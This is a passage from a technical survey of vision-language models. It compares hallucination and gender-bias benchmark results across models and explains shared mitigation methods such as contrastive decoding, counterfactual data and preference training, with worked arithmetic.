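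Which side of a model responds more to retraining also depends on its architecture. In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) retrained either the image side or the text side of two models on faces that contradict gender stereotypes and kept the other side fixed. For CLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, the accuracy gap between men and women in pictures of two people was 30 points. Retraining the text side reduced it to 17 points and retraining the image side to 8. For PaliGemma2, which generates text, retraining the text side had the larger effect. Both models took the same gender test, so a difference in task cannot explain the contrast. A side that responds well to retraining isn't necessarily where the bias began, because one side can learn to compensate for the other.

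A generative model can also go wrong in more ways than a detector. The detector GLIP does not generate text, so earlier words in a sentence cannot cause its errors. In a generative model, the language layers process both words and image tokens, and either can trigger the expectation behind an error. Tracing an error to the language model therefore does not show that the language prior caused it.

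Two of the studies examined Qwen2-VL-7B, and their results do not suggest a single point of failure. In the blue-banana test, the visible colour overtook the expected one at about layer 20 of 28 on average. In the occupation test, the female association peaked between layers 12 and 16 and then weakened. In the late layers, the image thus often prevailed over expectation for colour, but a gender association drawn from the image weakened. The measurements are not fully comparable, because Nooralahzadeh and colleagues read the last token and Marin-Llobet and colleagues read the image tokens.

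A more direct test could use LLaVA-1.6 with the Mistral language model. Liu and colleagues found 30 components in this model that were more active during object hallucination, and Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested the same model on gender. Researchers could weaken those components and show the model pictures of women in settings it associates with men. If it then hallucinated fewer objects and misidentified fewer women as men, without becoming worse at describing men, the two kinds of error would probably share a mechanism.

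## Comparing scores across many models

If the same cause leads models to describe a fork that isn't in the image and to call a woman a man, models that rarely make one error should rarely make the other. Several benchmarks have scored the same models for both hallucination and bias, but their results differ even on whether models that hallucinate less are more or less biased.

### Faithfulness and bias in news photographs

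Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza (2025), in *Bias in the Picture*, tested 15 models on 1,343 news photographs, each paired with an open-ended question. They labelled the photographs for age, gender, race, occupation and sport. Each model gave an answer and a rationale of two or three sentences, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the response on a scale of 100:

$$\text{Faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}} \qquad \text{Bias} = 100 \times \frac{\text{biased opinions}}{\text{all opinions}}$$

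Narayanan and colleagues conclude that higher faithfulness does not guarantee lower bias, but they do not report a correlation coefficient. Newly calculated from their 15 pairs of scores, the coefficient is +0.52, on a scale from −1 to +1 where 0 means no straight-line relationship. GPT-4o rated the more faithful models as slightly more biased, with bias scores 1.7 points higher on average for every 10 additional points of faithfulness.

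That is weak evidence of a real relationship. With only 15 models, the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.82. Without the three most faithful models (Phi-4, Gemini 2.0 and Janus-Pro), the correlation falls to 0.18. The correlation across all 15 models also differs by type of question. It is +0.70 for sport and +0.35 for occupation, but only +0.14 for age, +0.08 for race and −0.18 for gender. Most of the relationship therefore comes from topics that people don't usually mean by social bias.

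The judge, GPT-4o, adds more uncertainty. All the bias scores lie between 9.5 and 19.6, and the scoring guide calls anything from 10 to 29 "slight bias". GPT-4o also may not have followed the formula closely. The guide's example of a neutral sentence, about an executive and an assistant, scores about 4, although a sentence without biased opinions should score 0.

A model can also get a low bias score by saying less. If it describes a woman's white coat but offers no opinion about her, its answer contains no opinion to count as biased. Narayanan and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-VL, which had the lowest bias score, avoided describing people's demographic characteristics and gave less informative answers. But caution should also reduce unsupported claims, so on its own it would make the more faithful models look less biased. The positive correlation must have another source, perhaps that fuller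 answers contain both more correct details and more opinions.

### Benchmarks that cover several failures

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 30 models on 32 tasks in the MultiTrust-X benchmark. The models' general ability correlated with their overall scores for truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy at 0.69. The correlation was 0.60 in an earlier version with 21 models, *MULTITRUST* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

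The separate parts of the overall score were much less closely related. Scores for truthfulness, avoiding toxic output and recognising private information were somewhat correlated, possibly because all three require accurate perception. Most other pairs were only weakly correlated. For example, Gemini 1.0 Pro scored higher than DeepSeek-VL on both measures of truthfulness (65 and 67, compared with 55 and 40) but lower on bias and preference (28, compared with 74).

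Three other benchmarks publish scores for both hallucination and bias:

- Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *REVAL*, tested 26 models on more than 140,000 questions. The hallucination questions cover eight types of error, such as wrong attributes, wrong counts and absent objects.
- *VHELM* (2024) tested 22 models. It included POPE for hallucination and a set called PAIRS for bias. PAIRS asks, for instance, whether a person is a dentist or a dental hygienist when the picture does not show which, so the right answer is "unclear".
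- Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MMDT*, tested ten models that answer questions about images. They measured bias by how unevenly a model's answers favoured one group over another.

The table gives new calculations from the published scores. A positive number means that the models that hallucinated less were also less biased.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| REVAL | 18 of 26 | +0.79 |
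| VHELM | 16 proprietary models | +0.75 |
| MMDT | 10 | −0.29 |
| Bias in the Picture | 15 | −0.52 |

The 18 models from REVAL include the weakest and the strongest overall. The VHELM calculation leaves out the six open-weight models because they often did not follow the required answer format, which would lower their scores on any test.

VHELM's correlation of +0.75 depends heavily on one company's models. Anthropic's three Claude 3 models had the lowest POPE scores of the 16 models, from 74% to 77%, and two of them answered only 8% and 13% of the PAIRS questions correctly. Without these three models, the correlation falls to +0.30. Removing a single model, Llama-3.2, changes MMDT's correlation from −0.29 to −0.46.

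### Fair scores from refusals and guesses

Llama-3.2 had the lowest group unfairness in MMDT, at 0.033, compared with 0.142 for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues attribute this to Llama-3.2 refusing too many questions. They also measured "overkill fairness", which is when a model gets historical facts wrong for the sake of fairness. Llama-3.2 scored 0.995 on this measure and GPT-4o scored 0.152 (lower is better).

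Random guessing can also look fair, because it favours no group. In MMDT, LLaVA had the second-worst hallucination score but the third-lowest group unfairness. A weak model may therefore appear less biased simply because its answers have little to do with the picture, which could explain part of the negative correlation.

On three of its seven fairness tasks, MultiTrust-X gives higher scores to models that refuse to answer more often. Two of these are among the three tasks used to calculate the bias and preference score, so DeepSeek-VL's large lead over Gemini 1.0 Pro may therefore reflect more frequent refusals. Refusing is the right response when the image doesn't contain enough information to answer the question, as in PAIRS. But a single fairness score does not distinguish a model that refuses for that reason from one that refuses whenever an image shows a person.

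### Robustness in the same benchmarks

"Robustness" in these benchmarks mostly means handling typing errors, damaged images and deliberate attacks. MMDT's co-occurrence questions come closest to measuring robustness to misleading priors. They test whether a model relies on how often things appear together in its training data.

Amazon's Nova Pro had the best average across MMDT's hallucination tests, 46.9%, but the worst score of the ten models on the co-occurrence questions, 42.1%. Its average was high partly because it correctly answered 70.8% of a set of questions that came after misleading text. GPT-4o did best on co-occurrence, with 53.7%. The models that did better on these questions were also somewhat more biased, with a correlation of −0.48 on the same scale as the table. MMDT's hallucination tests include only questions that were difficult for several other models, so these scores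 are weak evidence of how models perform on ordinary pictures.

VHELM also includes Bingo, a hallucination test with some pictures that contradict well-known facts. Across the 16 proprietary models, POPE and Bingo scores correlated at −0.55. Claude 3 Opus had the lowest POPE score but the fourth-highest Bingo score. POPE counts correct yes-or-no answers, while Bingo uses a judging model to rate free answers from 1 to 5. Even so, if two hallucination tests rank the same models so differently, a correlation between hallucination and bias will depend on which test a researcher chooses.

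### Does size help against misleading context?

The largest comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), covers robustness but not hallucination. It includes 194 models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Like CLIP, these models choose which of several texts best matches an image and don't write captions.

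In ImageNet, the general test, the model names what is in a picture. The other two tests include misleading cues. In CelebA, the model classifies a celebrity's hair as blond or not blond, and the cue is gender, because few of the blond celebrities are men. In UrbanCars, it classifies a car as a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. Each car is pasted onto a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow, and the background and object are the cues.

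Sarridis and colleagues score CelebA and UrbanCars by the subgroup on which a model does worst:

$$\text{Worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \text{Accuracy}_g$$

CelebA has four subgroups, such as blond men, and UrbanCars has eight, such as pickups in a city next to a traffic light. If a model correctly classifies 95% of blond women and 60% of blond men, its score can be no higher than 60%.

| | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
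|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change when only model size increases (points) | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

Larger models are usually better at naming objects, but size hardly predicts how well they resist two misleading cues at once. Two models scored nearly the same on ImageNet (83.0% and 83.1%) but 31.2% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

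The last row of the table comes from 26 comparisons of models that differ in size but share the same family, training data, image resolution and patch size (the size of the squares into which a model divides an image). On UrbanCars, the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. A few large drops, including one from 82.4% to 34.4%, account for much of the average loss of 4.2 points, so this average is better evidence that larger size does not reliably help than that it does harm. The near-zero correlation also depends on the wording of the candidate texts. It rose from 0.05 to 0.19 with 80 standard templates but remained well below the figure for ImageNet.

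Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of context. Model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 when the background and the nearby object both fitted the car, but at 0.16 when both conflicted with it. This resembles the skateboarder example, where combining the cue with the prior helped with the men but led to errors with the women.

The study also offers a rough test of whether the same models resist both misleading social cues, as in CelebA, and non-social ones, as in UrbanCars. Six models ranked in the top 20 on both tests, compared with about two expected by chance. However, four of the six belong to the closely related SigLIP and SigLIP2 families, so their shared design and training could explain the overlap.

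Training data predicted robustness more consistently than size did. Sarridis and colleagues attribute a 25-point difference on UrbanCars between two datasets of similar size to careful selection of the training examples. But that difference is between averages over models that also differ in other ways. Another pair of datasets, one filtered and one unfiltered, shows no such benefit. Each has a billion examples, and models trained on either averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, although those trained on the filtered set scored 23 points higher on ImageNet.

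### What a correlation across models cannot settle

As with the diffusion models, differences in general ability could make hallucination and bias scores rise and fall together without a common cause. If perception is the only link between the two scores and the relationships are straight lines, the expected correlation is

$$r_{\text{hallucination, bias}} = r_{\text{hallucination, perception}} \times r_{\text{bias, perception}}$$

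REVAL also scores perception. Across the same 18 models, the perception score correlates at 0.80 with the hallucination score and 0.83 with the bias score. Perception alone would therefore produce a correlation of 0.66 between hallucination and bias, most of the 0.79 in the table. Adjusting for perception leaves a correlation of 0.39, which could be due to chance with so few models. The adjustment may remove too much, though, because a hallucination test partly measures perception.

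REVAL makes this problem worse because its models range from early systems that failed most of the tests to GPT-4o. When ability varies that much, almost any two scores will correlate across models.

The comparison of 194 models shows that such a correlation can be misleading. Larger models did better on CelebA overall, but not when compared with models that differed only in size. Larger models also tend to differ from smaller ones in other ways, including their training data, and those differences could explain the overall pattern.

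Al Sahili et al. (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, also found that the source of the data mattered most for fairness in CLIP-like models, and that bigger models and datasets were not automatically fairer. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that going from 10 billion to 100 billion examples narrowed accuracy gaps between groups but did not weaken the association between gender and occupation.

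Comparing models from the same family keeps more of these factors constant. In VHELM, Claude 3 Haiku and the larger Claude 3 Opus had similar POPE scores, 76.8% and 74.4%, but answered 8.0% and 58.7% of the PAIRS questions correctly. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about 89% and 88% on POPE, but Pro scored 17 points higher on PAIRS. A later version of GPT-4o improved from 87.3% to 95.4% on PAIRS, while its POPE score fell from 87.9% to 86.6%. In these cases, bias changed without a matching change in object hallucination. GPT-4o mini was an exception, scoring lower than the full GPT-4o on both tests.

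Safety training is one possible reason for these differences. A developer can train a model to answer "unclear" to questions about people without changing how it answers questions about objects such as forks. MultiTrust-X reports that training one model to refuse raised its fairness score but made it less truthful. Such training could also hide a real common cause of hallucination and bias. If two models rely equally on their priors but only one has learned to avoid questions about gender, they will have matching hallucination scores but different bias scores.

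The bias scores may partly measure how models react to image features unrelated to gender. Hirota (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, found that small changes unrelated to gender, such as shifting an image's colours or covering a random object, affected models' answers. As with GLIP and kitchens, a model that reacts to the surroundings can appear to be reacting to gender.

The samples are also effectively smaller than they look because some of the models are closely related. Five of VHELM's 16 proprietary models are versions of Gemini 1.5, and the two versions of Flash have identical scores on both POPE and PAIRS, so counting both Flash versions adds almost no information.

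A model's score is an average over many pictures, so it doesn't show whether different errors occur in the same pictures. Two models could each hallucinate an object in 10% of captions and get a person's gender wrong in 10%. One might make both errors in the same pictures, where the scene strongly suggests something that isn't there, while the other makes them in different pictures. Their scores would be the same, but only the first model's errors would suggest a common cause.

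## Mitigation methods the three fields share

Researchers who study hallucination, social bias and misleading priors use separate benchmarks, but they have borrowed many of the same remedies. Most of these belong to four families:

| Method | Early target | Also used against |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a prior-only prediction | Language bias in answers to questions about images | Hallucination, social bias |
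| Rebalanced or counterfactual data | Skewed training sets of all kinds | All three problems |
| More weight on image tokens | Language bias in answers to questions about images | Hallucination, gender bias |
| Preference training | Unwanted answers from language models | Hallucination |

A remedy that helps with all three problems is evidence that they may have a common cause only if it works for the reason its designers gave. Several re-analyses have found that such remedies work for other reasons.

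### From question-only branches to contrastive decoding

In visual question answering, a model can often guess the answer from the question alone. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) reports that a model given no images correctly answers about 44% of the questions in VQA v2, a standard dataset.

Cadene and colleagues use such a guesser during training. They attach a question-only branch to the main model. The branch produces a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, and the program multiplies the main model's scores by these numbers:

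$$f_{\text{train}}(v, q) = f(v, q) \times \sigma(b(q))$$

Here $f$ denotes the main model's scores for image $v$ and question $q$, $b$ is the branch's output, and $\sigma$ maps that output to the range from 0 to 1. For a question about the colour of a banana, the branch favours "yellow". In the paper's example, when the picture shows a yellow banana, the multiplication raises the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.94. The training loss, which measures the error, falls from 0.22 to 0.06, so the main model learns little from this picture. When the banana is green, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20, and the model learns more. Cadene and colleagues remove the branch after training, so the main model has to answer without it.

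RUBi therefore changes what the model learns, without subtracting anything when the model answers. Learned-Mixin (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer), published the same year, also trains the main model together with a question-only one. Counterfactual VQA (Niu and colleagues, 2021) instead applies the correction when the model answers, by subtracting the effect of the question alone. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) cites Counterfactual VQA as an example of contrastive decoding.

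Contrastive decoding means choosing each word after subtracting the scores the model gives when its input has been degraded. Leng and colleagues introduced the best-known version for images, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), in 2023 to reduce object hallucination. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, describe how it works. For each word, the program runs the model twice, once on the image and once on a copy with added noise, and combines the scores:

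$$z_{\text{new}} = (1 + a)\,z - a\,z'$$

Here $z$ is a word's score with the original image, $z'$ is its score with the noisy one, and $a$ sets the strength of the correction, usually 1. The program also discards every word whose probability with the original image is less than a set fraction, usually a tenth, of the top word's probability. This "plausibility constraint" prevents the subtraction from promoting absurd words.

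Suppose a model is choosing between "man" and "woman", with $a = 1$:

| | "man" | "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Original image ($z$) | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Degraded image ($z'$) | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Result ($2z - z'$) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The answer changes from "man" to "woman". Noise hardly lowered the score for "man" but lowered the score for "woman" by a full point, so the details it hid must have supported "woman". Any value of $a$ above 0.5 would have changed the answer.

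People often describe this as subtracting the prior, but Bayes' rule gives a slightly different picture. If the degraded run gives exactly the prior, then, apart from a constant,

$$z_{\text{new}} = \log p(y \mid x) + (1 + a)\,\log \frac{p(v \mid y, x)}{p(v \mid x)}$$

The prior still counts once, while the evidence from the image counts $1 + a$ times. In the example, the prior favours "man" by 1.2 and the image favours "woman" by 0.8. Setting $a = 1$ doubles the 0.8 to 1.6, which outweighs the prior.

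Giving the image extra weight helps a model that underweights it but harms one that already weighs it correctly. In the earlier hypothetical set of 1,000 skateboarders, the prior odds were 9 to 1 for a man and the visible cue was worth 3 to 1. Setting $a = 1$ raises the cue to 9 to 1, equal to the prior odds. At any higher value, the model would follow the cue, getting most of the women right but making more mistakes overall.

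The result is better when a model counts its prior twice, as if the odds were 81 to 1, and has a cue that is right 95% of the time. With $a = 1$, the cue's odds of 19 to 1 count as 361 to 1, which outweigh the prior, so the model correctly follows the cue.

### Which kind of gender bias subtraction can reduce

The formula suggests that subtraction suits context-to-gender bias better than gender-to-context bias. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not an experimental result.

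A model that calls a girl on a skateboard a boy is relying on the skateboard rather than on her appearance. Noise may hide her face and hair but leave the outline of someone on a skateboard. The degraded run then favours "boy" because of the skateboard, and subtracting its scores lowers the score for that word. If the noise hides the skateboard too, the method fails. The skateboard then influences only the original run, so the subtraction amplifies its influence as if it were evidence that the person is a boy.

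In gender-to-context bias, the visible person triggers the stereotype, as when a model described the man with the banana as wearing a suit. Suppose "suit" scores 2.0 and "shirt" 1.8 with the original image, and 1.0 and 1.4 when noise hides the man. With $a = 1$, the results are 3.0 and 2.2, so the invented suit's lead grows from 0.2 to 0.8. The formula raises any word that scores higher with the original image, whether the gain comes from visible cloth or from the model recognizing a man.

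Self-Debias, which Schick and colleagues developed for text, could in principle avoid this problem. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* that it adds a prompt that encourages biased output and compares the resulting word probabilities with the ordinary ones. The image stays the same, so the man is visible in both runs, and "suit" should be more likely in the run with the added prompt. Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) uses almost the same design against hallucination. It puts a misleading instruction before the prompt and leaves the image unchanged.

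Self-Debias had little effect when Xiao and colleagues applied it to three vision-language models. They tested it on the ten occupation pairs with the most gender bias in GenderBias-VL, the set of gender-swapped pictures of people at work. The bias score went from 23.2 to 23.3 for LLaVA-1.5, from 15.7 to 14.8 for Qwen3-VL and from 16.2 to 13.6 for InternVL2. This may be because the prompt did not make the models much more biased, which would leave little to subtract.

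### Mixing predictions for different groups

Xiao and colleagues' own method, Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding (August 2026), mixes predictions instead of subtracting one from another. For gender, it has four steps:

1. Using 1,000 photographs of people of each gender, train a simple classifier at each layer of the image encoder and connector. Each classifier gives a direction that separates the two genders.
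2. When a new picture arrives, move its activations along these directions, away from the gender shown. This produces a counterfactual version of the picture inside the model, without editing any pixels.
3. Run both versions through the language model. For each word, find the layer, among the middle and late ones, where the two predictions differ most.
4. Mix the two sets of scores from that layer, discard implausible words and choose the next word.

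The mixture is

$$z_{\text{new}} = w\,z + (1 - w)\,z_c$$

where $z_c$ is the score for the counterfactual version and $w$ depends on how certain each prediction is. Xiao and colleagues chose these weights because they thought a plain average might dilute each group's perspective. With their standard setting and two groups, however, $w$ can only lie between about 0.41 and 0.59, so the result is close to a plain average.

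Suppose a picture shows a woman at a desk, and "secretary" scores 2.0 and "CEO" 1.6. In the counterfactual version, the scores are 1.2 and 2.0. Averaging each answer's two scores gives 1.6 for "secretary" and 1.8 for "CEO", so the model answers "CEO". A picture of a man at the same desk would have the second pair of scores originally and the first pair in its counterfactual version, so the averages would be the same. If the shift changes nothing except gender, gender no longer affects the answer.

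Xiao and colleagues' method is closer in implementation to the similar techniques for hallucination than their claim that the two "differ fundamentally in both objective and implementation" suggests. Both approaches run the model on an altered input and combine two sets of scores with weights that add up to one. Both also use the plausibility constraint, which Xiao and colleagues took from earlier decoding work. Setting $a = -0.5$ in the contrastive formula gives a plain average of the two sets of scores.

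The sign of $a$ matters because a positive value exaggerates the difference between the two inputs, whereas averaging them reduces it. Averaging should therefore reduce gender-to-context bias, where the person's gender ought to make no difference. Bias in the other direction, as with the girl on the skateboard, needs a positive $a$, because averaging in a more male version would weaken the evidence that she is a girl.

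On the GenderBias-VL pairs, the method reduced bias much more than Self-Debias did, with little change in accuracy:

| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.2 | 7.9 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.7 | 4.1 | 77.7 | 76.0 |
| InternVL2 | 16.2 | 9.1 | 76.1 | 78.8 |

The stable accuracy is good evidence that the method does more than make the answers vaguer. The comparison with other methods is less certain, because Xiao and colleagues tuned the strength of their shift on a tenth of each test set but left the other methods at their original settings.

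The correction can also overshoot. In one example, the model gave the right answer, "legal secretary", a probability of 93.7% for the original picture and 77.3% for the gender-swapped one. With the new method, the probabilities were 75.5% and 82.2%. The bias score measures only the size of the gap, so it fell from 16.4 to 6.6, even though the model now favoured the other gender and its probability for the original picture had dropped by 18 points.

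### Rebalanced and counterfactual data

Researchers can change the data that produced a prior instead of correcting the prior itself. VQA v2 pairs each question with two similar pictures that have different answers. This weakened the language prior but did not remove it, since a model can still score 44% without images.

Simple resampling has had modest results. On VQA-CP, whose training and test answers follow different patterns, Cadene and colleagues report that their model reached 38.5% accuracy with ordinary training, 40.4% with balanced sampling, and 42.1% when they balanced the answers for each question type. RUBi reached 47.1%.

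Balancing the training data involves the same trade-off as contrastive decoding. With equal numbers of male and female skateboarders, the prior odds are 1 to 1, so the model relies on the visible cue and becomes more accurate on women but less accurate overall.

It is also hard to balance everything in a dataset that might create an expectation. Burns and colleagues balanced only the numbers of men and women, and this did not help. MSCOCO's 80 kinds of object form 3,160 pairs, so balancing every pair by gender would mean filling 6,320 categories, many of which have few or no real photographs.

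Counterfactual data can fill some of these gaps. Xiao and colleagues describe methods that generate pictures with a person's gender changed and add them to the training set. Hirota and colleagues (2023) instead train their method, LIBRA, on captions they deliberately made biased. For hallucination, *SHIELD* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work that altered training data to weaken links between objects that often appear together.

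The label on a counterfactual example can train a model either to use a visual detail, such as whether a fork is present, or to ignore one, such as a nurse's gender. One training set can do both because each example has its own label, whereas contrastive decoding applies the same $a$ to both kinds of detail. But training data is expensive, which Xiao and colleagues give as their reason for working at the decoding stage.

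### More weight on the image

Another approach makes the answer depend more on the relevant parts of the image. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) describes two early versions, HINT and SCR. Both use human hints about which parts of an image matter for a question, and during training they measure how much a small change in each region would affect the answer. HINT penalizes the model when its ranking of the regions differs from the human ranking, and SCR penalizes it when an unimportant region has more influence than an important one.

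Newer work concentrates on attention inside the language model. *When Images Speak Louder* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 image tokens, about ten times the usual number of text tokens. Yet the image's share of attention drops sharply after the first few layers and falls further as the response gets longer. *Same Attention, Different Truths* found, however, that low attention is not the whole explanation.

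Cao and colleagues block the strongest half of the attention to image tokens in selected layers and compare the result with the normal output:

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p \times \left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{blocked}}}\right)^{a}$$

Taking logarithms turns this into the contrastive formula, so giving the image more weight in this way is also a form of subtraction. Blocking all attention to the image worked badly, apparently because it damaged the model too much for its output to be a useful comparison.

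SHIELD changes the image tokens directly. The model first writes a quick caption. SHIELD then compares each image token with the caption's words and makes the tokens that match well up to twice as strong. Huang and colleagues argue that a mistake in the caption does no harm, because an invented object will not match any part of the picture. This is plausible for an invented fork, but less so when the caption calls a girl a "boy", because that word could match her tokens quite well.

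SHIELD then subtracts the average output that the encoder gives for pure noise, and finally applies contrastive decoding with an image altered to mislead the encoder. SHIELD reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mention an absent object from 48.8% to 36.6%. Part of this gain may come from its plausibility constraint, which limits random sampling to words at least 35% as probable as the top one. The original model sampled from all words.

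ViD also gives the image more weight, masking attention to reduce gender bias. The direction of the bias should matter here too, since more attention to a man's appearance could make the model more likely to predict a suit.

### Preference training

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and image, one better than the other. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding*, explain the most common method, direct preference optimization (DPO). Its loss is

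$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this training began, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one.

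Researchers first developed DPO to fit language models to human preferences in general. To reduce hallucination, they use a faithful description as the preferred answer and a hallucinated one as the rejected answer. In the RLHF-V dataset, people supplied the corrections, while in RLAIF-V other AI models judged the answers. BPO obtains rejected answers for training by distorting the image, as VCD does during decoding. The same loss would work with pairs of stereotyped and neutral captions, but the model learns only from the contrasts that the pairs contain.

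A known weakness of DPO is that its loss can improve even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, because the loss depends only on the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 10%, and training lowers the preferred one to 8% and the rejected one to 2%. The loss improves, but the 10 percentage points that the two answers lost go to other answers, some of which may be worse.

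To avoid this, Chen and colleagues train on good and bad answers separately. The model uses the bad answers to learn a distorted version of the image that makes hallucinations more likely, and contrastive decoding then uses this version in place of a noisy image. DPO lowered LLaVA-1.5's score on SEED-Bench, a test of general ability, from 58.6 to 57.4, and the new method avoided this small loss. But DPO reduced the hallucination rate on MMHal from 70% to 65%, while the new method left it at 69% to 70%.

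### Penalties for language bias

Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, proposed in May 2026 to penalize the language prior during training. They first measured how much training raised the probability of an answer $y$, with and without the image:

$$R = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, v)} \qquad B = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

While LLaVA-1.5 was learning to follow instructions about images, $R$ and $B$ rose almost together. Chen and Li conclude that the improvement came mainly from text. But some rise in $B$ is harmless, because a model that learns the usual length and wording of answers will predict them better even without an image.

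The difference $R - B$ is more informative because it measures the change in the factor by which the image raises the answer's probability, the image term in Bayes' rule. $R$ and $B$ rose together, so this factor hardly grew. During preference training, $B$ rose more than $R$ for the preferred answers, so the image's contribution shrank.

Chen and Li add a different penalty at each stage:

$$L_{\text{LBR}} = |B| \qquad L_{\text{LBP}} = -\log \sigma(-\beta B)$$

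Language Bias Regularization (LBR) keeps the model's predictions without an image close to their starting values while it learns to follow instructions. Language Bias Penalty (LBP) penalizes those predictions during preference training, when the model has already acquired a strong prior. Neither method needs extra data, and neither requires running the model a second time for each word it generates after training.

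LBR slightly improved most general scores but had only a modest effect on standard hallucination tests, while LBP had a larger one. On AMBER, which checks descriptions for unsupported statements, adding the LBP penalty to preference training reduced the share of responses with a hallucination from 25.9% to 18.5% for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 model and from 19.7% to 16.6% for the larger one. With a different set of 10,000 preference pairs, the rate for the smaller model fell only from 31.2% to 30.5%, so the benefit depends heavily on the data.

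Chen and Li also had people check detailed descriptions of 100 pictures. After plain DPO, the model invented fewer objects but made more mistakes in nearly every other category, including attributes, numbers and relations. CHAIR would show only the improvement. Both new penalties reduced several kinds of error.

These penalties act only on what a model can guess from text. They could reduce the expectation of a fork after "a knife and", but $B$ does not include an expectation about a person's gender that arises when the model recognizes a skateboard in the image. That expectation would count as part of the image's contribution, so there is little reason to expect the penalties to reduce context-to-gender bias.

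### Higher VQA-CP scores without better grounding

The remedies for language bias in visual question answering were the first to face thorough re-analysis. Shrestha and colleagues tested whether HINT and SCR improved VQA-CP scores because the models used the right parts of the image. They repeated the training with deliberately wrong hints, which pointed to the least relevant regions, and with random ones:

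| Hints used in training | HINT accuracy (%) | SCR accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant regions | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, changed every round | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The original model scored 40.1%, so both methods helped, but the content of the hints made no difference. A model trained without hints, but with a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero for 1% of the training examples, scored 48.9%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that these methods work by making the model fit its training data less closely, which weakens the language prior. HINT lowered accuracy on the training questions from 84.0% to 73.9%. Even with the correct hints, only 30% of HINT's right answers and 20% of SCR's depended mainly on a relevant region of the image.

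Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, tested how well a method can score on VQA-CP only by going against the training pattern. They wrote a program that ignores the image, identifies the question type from the first few words, and picks a random answer, favoring answers that were rare in training. They also took a standard model and discarded its top answer every time. The table shows accuracy in percent, and "ordinary" means questions that follow the training pattern.

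| | Yes/no, reversed | Number, reversed | Yes/no, ordinary | Number, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 43.0 | 12.2 | 79.5 | 49.6 |
| Random answers, rare ones preferred | 83.3 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 11.1 |
| Ordinary model, top answer struck out | 82.4 | 27.6 | 44.1 | 25.0 |
| Best published method in their comparison | 72.8 | 31.1 | – | – |

The random program beat every published method in the comparison on both types of question, but it failed almost completely on open questions such as "What color is the banana?", where a lucky guess is much less likely.

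RUBi's results fit this criticism. Accuracy rose from 42.9% to 68.7% on yes-or-no questions and from 12.8% to 20.3% on number questions, but stayed at 43.2% on all other questions. These results provide no evidence that the model got better at using the image for open questions, though they don't prove that it only learned to reverse the usual answers.

Teney and colleagues also criticize many researchers for tuning their methods on the VQA-CP test questions and for checking ordinary performance after retraining on VQA v2, whose more balanced answers hide the loss of accuracy. To illustrate the problem, Teney and colleagues used their own method, which penalizes a model for giving the right answer when a random picture replaces the original. It raised accuracy on the reversed test from 38.8% to 55.4%, above every published method in the comparison, but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions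 from 64.7% to 54.2%. After retraining on VQA v2, the drop was much smaller, from 59.9% to 57.2%.

A milder version of this penalty raised accuracy on open questions from 44.0% to 46.0% in the reversed test, but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on ordinary ones. Teney and colleagues think some of this improvement is real and recommend judging methods by open questions alone.

### Contrastive decoding and the "yes" answer

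Contrastive decoding has faced a similar challenge over its results on POPE, a test that asks whether an object is in an image. Yin and colleagues ran visual contrastive decoding (VCD) on LLaVA-1.5 and recorded how often the model answered "yes". The correct answer is "yes" for 50% of the questions.

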